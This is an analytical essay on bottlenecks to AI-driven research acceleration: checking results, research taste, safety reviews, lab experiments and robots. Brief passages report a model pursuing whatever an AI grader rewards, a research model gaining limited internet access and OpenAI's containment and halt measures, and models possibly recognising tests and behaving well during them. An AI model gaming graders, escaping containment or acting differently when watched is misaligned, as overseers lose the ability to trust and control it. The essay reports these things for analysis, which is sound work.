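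He isn't sure how realistic this is. Rivals that used AI could undercut firms that refused, which would put pressure on them to give in. That pressure is much weaker on a public hospital or a state monopoly. If too many organisations refused, Reed suggests, AI companies might start their own businesses in one industry after another to produce the data themselves, which would also take years and a lot of money.

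## Checking results and choosing what to try

Records of people at work are useful for training only if a company can tell good work from bad. Research requires the same judgment. The assumption's third claim is that AI systems can check results as fast as they produce them. The time needed for verification, which means finding out whether a result is correct or useful, varies enormously. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in minutes, while researchers may argue for years about whether a line of work was worth starting.

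### Why cheap checking matters twice

Reinforcement learning trains a model by checking its attempts and scoring them. It takes so many attempts that each score has to require almost no time or effort. A developer can't train a model this way if every score needs a week-long experiment or an afternoon of an expert's time.

Once the trained system does research, tests separate its good ideas from its bad ones. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to come up with an idea, and one idea in ten works. If a test takes six minutes, finding a good idea takes 11 hours on average. An AI system that comes up with ideas ten times faster cuts this to 2 hours. But if a test takes ten hours, the same system cuts the time only from 110 hours to 101.

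When tests are slow, choosing better ideas, a skill called research taste, helps far more than generating ideas faster. If half of the AI system's ideas worked, it would find a good one in about 20 hours instead of 101. AI systems therefore need taste most where checking is slow, which is also where developers can collect the fewest scores to train it.

### From proofs to research directions

The table ranks research tasks from easy to hard to check. The costs are rough.

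| Task | How to check a result | Cost of one check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | A computer checks every step | Minutes to hours of computing | The proof may be of the wrong statement |
| Faster code for running a model | Run the old and new versions and compare them | Minutes | Rare inputs that now give different answers |
| A fix for a failure that a benchmark measures | Train a small model and run the benchmark | Perhaps an hour on one chip | Failures that the benchmark doesn't cover |
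| A new network design | Train models of several sizes | Days to months on many chips | Different behaviour in still larger models |
| A research direction | Pursue it and see what comes of it | Years | Better directions that nobody pursued |

Checking a new material or drug would also require a laboratory. Even conceptual breakthroughs can be slow to verify. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discuss how this can take a century.

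Tasks near the top of the table are often called "number-go-up" tasks, because success is a number that anyone can measure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, considers them suitable to delegate even to untrusted AI systems. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

A quick check can also pass bad results, and this matters more as AI systems produce more of them. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 improvements, of which 10 are real, and the test passes all 10 along with 5% of the others. About 60 proposals then pass, and about 50 of them are not real improvements. A second test with the same error rate would remove nearly all of those 50 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. It would help much less if the AI system had learned to exploit a flaw that both tests shared.

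Developers see this behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of a new model, but we would expect it from training on scores that capture only part of the goal.

### Checking 722 mathematics papers

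Mathematics has the best checks of any research field. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports, so it published progress on about one in eleven.

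OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who took a week to referee each manuscript would need about 14 years to check them all.

Formal proofs avoid most of this work because a computer can check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

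OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Three known errors in several hundred unformalised papers is a good record, but the sign error shows how an unchecked mistake spreads when AI systems build on each other's results. An automated research programme could build on a wrong result many times before anyone noticed.

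Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the paper says it does. Xena, for example, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the statement doesn't exclude it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and it is still adding formal proofs.

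Reading a theorem's statement is usually much quicker than reading its proof, but there are exceptions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, the author's computer ran out of memory compiling it, and Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 processor cores.

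These costs are small compared with those of refereeing everything by hand, and they should fall as mathematicians build up libraries of trusted definitions. So in mathematics, checking can nearly keep up with discovery, but understanding takes longer. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), and OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

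### More code than finished software

Software is easier to check than most things, but the checks are far less complete than a formal proof. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers, but only in the cases someone thought of. Another programmer normally also reads the code, and users later find out how good the program is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they submitted, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. That is encouraging, but reversals are a weak test of quality, because a harmless change may not be worth making. Developers who have to submit twice as many changes can also split their work into smaller pieces.

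Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't keep pace with coding activity either.

If Amdahl's law explained the whole gap, coding would account for about 36% of the work behind a release, and infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The gap probably has other causes too. The 180% is the top of a range, teams may be putting more into each release, and some of the extra code may be experiments not meant for publication. But the drop from code to releases to downloads is what we would expect if deciding what to build and checking that it works have not sped up nearly as much as writing code.

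AI companies can avoid part of this problem. Their researchers often write code for a single experiment, and that code doesn't need to be as polished as a commercial product or attract customers. The researchers still need to know that the experiment measured what they intended, because a bug can make a useless idea look good.

### When only the easy parts speed up

If AI mainly speeds up the parts of AI research that are easy to check, the result may be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which research accelerates only until the other parts become bottlenecks.

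Their example has two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, then the overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let A₂ be the part that AI can improve because results are easy to check. A₁ stays at 1 and A₂ starts at 1, so A starts at 0.5.

| A₂ | A | Total gain in A | Rise in A from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
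| 1 | 0.50 | None | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33-fold | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82-fold | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2-fold | 0% |

Unlimited progress on A₂ only doubles overall efficiency, A, and most of that gain comes early. As A₂ improves, further progress on it barely raises A. The feedback loop therefore weakens, because better AI depends on A.

The acceleration can end before the gains do. In one example with a very strong loop, a 1% rise in A increases the amount AI systems add to A₂ each month by 4%, and past discoveries have no direct effect on later ones. Overall efficiency accelerates at first, but the acceleration ends once A₂ has grown by half, when A is only 20% above its starting point.

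If people keep improving A₁, overall efficiency also keeps rising, but eventually only about as fast as they improve it. A company could see very large gains in the parts that AI has taken over and still have to wait for human researchers to come up with a better architecture.

How severe this is depends on how much the two parts differ. AI systems probably help somewhat with every part, and processes that need less compute leave more for testing architectures. The example also assumes that A₂ accounts for only half of the initial cost. If A₂ accounted for 99%, unlimited progress on it would make training a hundred times more efficient.

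The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities gives a similar result for the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to sustain the feedback loop, but broad capabilities accelerate with them only if they keep responding to better algorithms. For this to happen, E, the strength of the loop, must stay above 1 after adding a term for the change in that response.

For instance, if E is 1.3, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. But suppose each 1% rise in efficiency also reduces the responsiveness of broad capabilities by 0.5%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so their growth slows while algorithmic progress accelerates. AI could improve quickly in mathematics, games and software, but only a little in fields where results are hard to check.

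Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they point out that a narrow one could spread. An AI system that only tries to raise benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost every area. Whether it would look for such a discovery, or recognise its importance, depends partly on taste.

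### Whether AI systems have research taste

Taste in choosing research ideas is hard to measure because nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have turned out. Most tests therefore compare a model's choices with those of experienced researchers.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked researchers to score AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs of proposals with one preferred in each. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

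Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models were improving greatly at mathematics and coding during this period.

The test is too small to show that taste is getting worse. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance too. The gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers is less likely to be due to chance. But agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since experts disagree with each other about a quarter of the time even on pairs chosen for clear preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

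*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures more than 90,000 AI-written proposals against what research communities in four areas of computer science went on to pursue. The AI systems were reasonably good at finding the directions a community worked on, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

A benchmark like this would penalise an AI system for a good idea that humans had missed. To test for that, experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them. AI proposals that no human paper resembled got the lowest ratings, so they were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts were also predicting success, and they might underrate something truly unfamiliar.

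*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in political science. It compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The fields and scoring methods differ too much for current evidence to support a simple rule that AI systems are good at methods and bad at questions, or the reverse.

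AI systems do better at choosing the next experiment once someone has set the problem. *TasteVal* (2026) measures this experimental taste against human experts. Hall and Myers say work of this kind suggests that AI's ability has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. Anthropic has also compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

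Good taste in choosing experiments would somewhat reduce the need for computing power. It is also easier to train than taste in choosing research directions, because a measurable improvement from an experiment can serve as a score.

### When good checks make taste less important

If results are easy enough to check, an AI system may not need much taste in choosing what to try. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

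Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then looked at the safety scores and tried again, keeping the model's general ability largely intact. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had not seen, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

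Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The automated researchers' best methods beat theirs. Starting the automated researchers from the humans' ideas didn't improve the results, so the humans' research taste seems to have added nothing.

Eight hours is a short time to develop a training method, and comparing the AI systems' best methods with the humans' best favours whichever side can try more ideas. But trying more ideas is a real advantage, because when a test takes 30 minutes and produces a number, a company can test many ideas even if most of them are bad.

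This doesn't generalise to all safety research, because Chen and colleagues chose failures with good benchmarks. They contrast these with tasks such as finding out what a model really knows, where no benchmark can settle the answer. *TASTE* covers research of this harder kind. Taken together, the two projects show that AI systems can already outperform experts at raising a given safety score and still be close to guessing when they judge which safety projects are worthwhile.

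### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

The most optimistic reading of this evidence is that AI research looks more like mathematics than political science. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI systems could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away.

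Patel changed his mind after seeing AI systems move from school competitions to open problems in about two years. An OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

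He thinks this matters even more for AI than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and many conjectures interest them mainly because solving them might lead to new theories. An AI company can use any recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain it. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be much more valuable in AI research, and current systems are very good at it.

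Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years before the 2017 paper that introduced it. They had identified attention, its central mechanism, before that paper. A persistent AI system that knew all the relevant papers might have combined their ideas sooner.

It would also have had to notice that the result was important. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor is modest in small training runs and enormous in large ones. An AI architecture can therefore pass a small-scale test and fail a large-scale one, or the other way round. In mathematics, Lean checks a proof the same way however important the theorem is, and nobody has to prove the theorem again at a larger scale. The analogy with mathematics works well for improvements that behave the same at every scale, but much less well for scale-dependent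 improvements, which produced most of the measured progress up to 2023.

Cindy Wu raises a different problem, which *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses. Before an AI system can raise a score, someone has to define one that it can't raise by cheating. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building general AI, and that getting them wrong leads to expensive repairs later.

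Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He adds that progress in one area tends to carry over to others, as it did with the transformer.

Prediction of unseen text is a strong example, because a model can't do well at it by memorising answers, and gains on it have led to more capable models for years. The video-game measure is much less convincing. GPT-6 Astra has come close to the maximum score on the unfamiliar games of *ARC-AGI-3* when its reasoning is preserved between turns, yet Patel himself says GPT-6 can't be his video editor.

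Developers could respond with longer and messier games, and GPT-6's successors would learn something from them. But people would again have to work out what the old measure had missed, as Wu describes. AI systems might take over this work too. For now, their results on tests of research taste give little reason to expect it to go as quickly as proving theorems.

Patel's case is therefore strongest for the narrow loop of training and running models more efficiently, where progress is easy to measure and automated researchers could make it quickly. His claim that this would produce experts in every field within about a year relies on gains in general learning, which are harder to measure and may not follow from gains in efficiency.

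### Safety review as a check that takes time

AI companies also need to check whether new models are safe to use. These checks can delay a software explosion even if the research runs smoothly, because new models can't speed anything up until companies start using them.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the barriers, and uses a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

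OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before staff use matters most for a fast takeoff, since an automated researcher would work inside the company. Delaying public release would affect the loop mainly by reducing the money available for chips.

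The September pause lasted eleven days, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Neither pause necessarily delayed research by its full length, because staff could do other work in the meantime. But they give an idea of how long a company takes to stop, investigate and satisfy itself that it can continue.

A two-week review adds about 15% to a three-month development cycle. If automated researchers shortened the cycle to one month, the same review would add almost 50%. Even if they could develop a new model instantly, two-week reviews would limit the company to 26 generations a year. The review is a delaying bottleneck at first and later sets a minimum length for each cycle, but it still leaves room for a great deal of progress within a year.

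Reviews would do more to slow an explosion if they became longer with each generation. More capable models can do more kinds of damage, and they may be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. Companies will probably use AI systems to speed up well-defined tests, but judging a safety case is harder to automate. Baig and colleagues point out that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future systems or working out whether a model intends to deceive, and no automatic score can confirm the answer.

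A review delays progress only while a company or government insists on it, unlike a shortage of chips. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Many expected AI systems to speed up research under human supervision at first, and later to carry out whole research cycles alone. One professor said that at that stage "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies would try to remove the humans "by all means".

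## Laboratory experiments and robots

The assumption's fourth claim is that robots let physical research keep pace with research done on computers. An AI company can automate the work people do on computers, but it can't make cells grow faster. A software explosion could happen even if this claim were false, because its experiments run on chips. But new medicines, materials and chip-making techniques need physical experiments, and so does most of the wider transformation.

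### What makes an experiment slow

A project's experiments take roughly this long:

rounds × (fixed duration + tests per round ÷ tests per day + handling time)

A round is a batch of experiments that can run in parallel. A new round starts when researchers need the previous results to decide what to do next. The fixed duration is how long the process itself takes, such as cells growing or an animal ageing. The wait for equipment and materials, in days, is the number of tests divided by the laboratory's daily capacity. Handling time is how long people or robots spend on the physical work, including redoing mistakes.

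The table applies this to two invented projects. Each needs six rounds of 80 tests, in a laboratory that can run four tests a day.

| | Improving a recipe for making protein | Extending the life of mice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration per round | 1 day | 900 days |
| Wait for equipment per round | 20 days | 20 days |
| Handling time per round | 9 days | 9 days |
| Total for six rounds | 180 days | 15.3 years |
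| Total with ten times the equipment and a tenth of the handling time | 23 days | 14.8 years |
| Speedup | 7.7-fold | 1.03-fold |

Robots and money greatly speed up the protein project but barely affect the mouse project. The mouse project gets much faster only if it needs fewer rounds. Clever planning might cut the six rounds to three and halve the time, but even a single round would take two and a half years.

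A laboratory with spare capacity can sometimes finish in fewer rounds by running more experiments at once. Suppose a chemist has to make three successive choices, each with ten options. Testing one choice at a time takes 30 experiments over three rounds, while testing every combination at once takes 1,000 experiments in a single round. This works for small reactions in plastic wells, but nobody can run 1,000 large clinical trials at once.

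### How much intelligence can buy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, approaches the same problem by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. In economics, a marginal return is how much one more unit of labour or capital adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

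He imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. They would still be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Far smarter physicists might not make much more progress, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

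Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

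The CRISPR example is good evidence that useful connections can go unnoticed for decades. How many more exist is harder to know, because we only hear about the ones somebody eventually noticed. Repeated success is also hard to interpret, since scientists who make one big discovery tend to get larger laboratories and better students.

The tenfold estimate already allows for slow experiments. Amodei is very sceptical that biologists could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments and hardware design have built-in delays, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce. AI can reduce the number of rounds and the handling time in the formula above, but not the fixed duration.

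A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees. He expects many limits to loosen over time, for instance if biologists can learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. But researchers must check a new shortcut against the slow method before trusting it, which can take as long as the slow method itself. Such shortcuts could therefore arrive too late to help in the first year or two, which matter most for a fast takeoff.

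### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and refine and six years to test in patients. If AI cut the first four years to zero, development would still take six years instead of ten, so it would be at most about 1.7 times as fast. A bigger speedup requires shorter trials. The table divides the six years of testing into three parts and shows what two kinds of improvement might do. All the figures are invented.

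| Part of the trials | Now | More hospitals and faster paperwork | The same, plus an early measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 2 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Following them up | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Analysis, approvals and gaps between trials | 1 year | 0.25 years | 0.25 years |
| Total | 6 years | 3.75 years | 1.75 years |
| Speedup of the whole programme, with instant discovery | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 5.7-fold |

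Clinical trials can finish sooner if more hospitals recruit patients in parallel, or if the drug is more effective and so needs fewer patients. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect any benefit. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. If the hospitals enrol a total of 20 patients a month, the weak drug's trial takes 40 months to fill and the strong drug's takes two and a half.

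Even a drug that works very well needs a large trial to reveal rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 treated patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Adding patients also won't reveal a side effect any sooner if it appears only in the third year.

The last column of the table relies on a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see who survives. This saves years if the early sign predicts the outcome, but it can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on a placebo.

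AI systems might discover better surrogates by analysing old medical records, which already contain years of follow-up. This would work best for new drugs that resemble old ones and worst for ageing, where Amodei thinks a reliable biological measure may be the most important thing researchers lack. Without one, according to Transformer, it might take 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing, even with AI.

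Simulation can save time by helping companies choose better drugs to test, even if each trial takes just as long. If one candidate in five works and each trial takes six years, a company that tests candidates one after another will need 30 years on average to find one that works. Testing five at once takes only six years, but requires five times as many patients and still leaves about a one-in-three chance that none of them works. If simulations raised the success rate to four in five, a single trial would usually be enough. Replacing the trial itself with a simulation is much harder, because the accuracy of simulated patients is limited by the data about real ones.

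Amodei thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year, which would be ten times faster than this example. He points out that mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. But the vaccines are close to a best case, because they worked very well and the virus quickly infected enough unvaccinated volunteers to show the difference. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds wouldn't see enough cases that quickly, even if the drug worked perfectly.

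### A laboratory with GPT-5 in charge of the experiments

Some experiments are quick enough for an AI system to make a large difference. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper recipe for making protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of burst bacteria, plus salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein the DNA encodes.

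GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, in wells that each contained a fiftieth of a millilitre. A program checked that the laboratory could carry out the design. Robotic arms and a moving track then carried the plates between machines that dispensed liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured how much fluorescent protein they produced. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch.

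Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of 480 plates had serious errors in GPT-5's designs. On one of them, a unit conversion mistake filled every well with only glucose and ribose.

It's harder to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when Smith and colleagues changed several things at once. They gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the best published recipe. They had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They didn't compare GPT-5 with a human team or a conventional optimisation program using the same equipment. However, GPT-5 proposed several of the published recipe's important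 ingredients before it had seen the paper, which suggests that it contributed more than a random search would have.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the machines' instructions. At first, copies of the same recipe gave very different results, so the staff diluted some ingredients and reformulated others until the machines could dispense them accurately. They tested the finalists in larger tubes by hand. They also bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, but most of the enzymes it suggested went untested because they weren't for sale.

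OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, describes repeated experimentation as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and autonomous laboratories as a way to remove it. The project's timing suggests that rounds of experiments could be much faster. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, while the reactions normally took 20 hours. This fixed reaction time therefore made up only about 4% of each round. The rest was spent running 238 plates through shared equipment, analysing results and preparing the next round. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for 30 hours instead of 20.

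A larger laboratory with better robots could probably do the same three rounds in a week or two. But fast tests are also less accurate, and the rapid test in small wells was an imperfect surrogate for the larger tubes. Two of the best recipes both produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes. In the wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, one produced 0.72 grams and the other 0.29. The results also varied by protein. When Smith and colleagues used one of the new recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in readily visible amounts.

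### Robots at the end of 2026

Ginkgo's machines are quick and precise, but each does one kind of job. People still do the work that requires more versatility, such as mixing ingredients, unpacking supplies and dealing with unexpected problems. They can keep doing it at first. Amodei suggests that an AI system could tell people which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. But to multiply this work a hundredfold, a company would need either a hundred times as many people or capable robots.

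In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models moved metal brackets from bulk bins to containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

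Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long each took, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). If it made 25 attempts and succeeded in 24, the true success rate could be from about 80% to nearly 100%.

Even a true 96% would be too low for many laboratory procedures. If a procedure has 20 steps and a robot completes each one 96% of the time, the whole procedure works only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works 98% of the time. Robots can make up for some of the difference by noticing mistakes and trying again. With one retry per failed step, the 96% robot would complete the procedure 97% of the time. But it can't retry a step if it has spilled the only sample.

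The same model is much less reliable at some other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate at closing a toolbox lid was 93%, up from 0% for an earlier model, and its success rate at taking down a hanging cup and placing it on a table was 75%, up from 29%. It swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from 0%. These are large gains, but a robot that fails at a task like sweeping about half the time would need a lot of supervision in a laboratory.

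General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with a head camera and three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

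The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, so it succeeded in only about a third of its attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

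The recent pace of improvement is more impressive than the scores. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best robot software outperforms an older model called π0. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in twelve months, then more than ninefold in the next three, to about 104 to 1. The ninefold rise looks less dramatic as a win rate, which went from about 92% of comparisons to 99%. But progress also sped up on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over the previous year, then to 43% in the same three months.

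Language models now hold the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of all software designed for robots. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that robotics is mainly an algorithms problem, since the sudden improvement came from models built for other purposes. If a software explosion produced much better general models, robots would probably benefit quickly. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year. However, this projection extrapolates from only three months of progress, and Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

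Forecasts about robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Recently, some experts have instead underestimated robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots learned them from video alone.

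### From simulation to real objects

A robot can practise in simulation around the clock without breaking anything, and a company can run thousands of simulations at once. But a simulator only approximates the physical world. It may get friction slightly wrong, treat a soft object as stiffer than it is, or leave out the short delay before a motor responds. A robot can learn to rely on these errors and then fail at the same task in the real world. Developers reduce this problem by varying the simulation's settings so widely that the robot can't depend on any one of them.

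The gap varies by task. A rigid bracket behaves much the same every time it is picked up, while a shirt folds differently each time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial performed only slightly worse when it moved to the real production line, after a few weeks of additional training, according to Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's maker, Apptronik. The laundry results suggest that soft objects are still difficult for robots to handle, even in a simulator.

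At Ginkgo's laboratory, GPT-5's early designs were valid on paper, but the machines had trouble dispensing thick liquids, and some ingredients came out of solution. A simulator would have predicted these problems only if its designers had already known about them. Experiments are most valuable when nobody knows what will happen, and simulation tends to be least reliable in those cases.

Good behaviour in a written scenario also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a physical one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so the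 failure rates in everyday use may differ. Still, the results are a reason to test an automated laboratory assistant at the bench as well as in conversation.

Real-world practice data for robots is scarce because the internet has no record of what a hand feels or how hard it grips. According to Scientific American, developers usually have a person steer the robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a model on the recordings. If each task takes 300 two-minute demonstrations, it needs ten hours of recordings. A laboratory with 200 different manual tasks would need 2,000 hours, which 50 operators could record in a week. Covering 100,000 tasks across the economy would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person, but 500 operators with 500 robots could finish in about a year.

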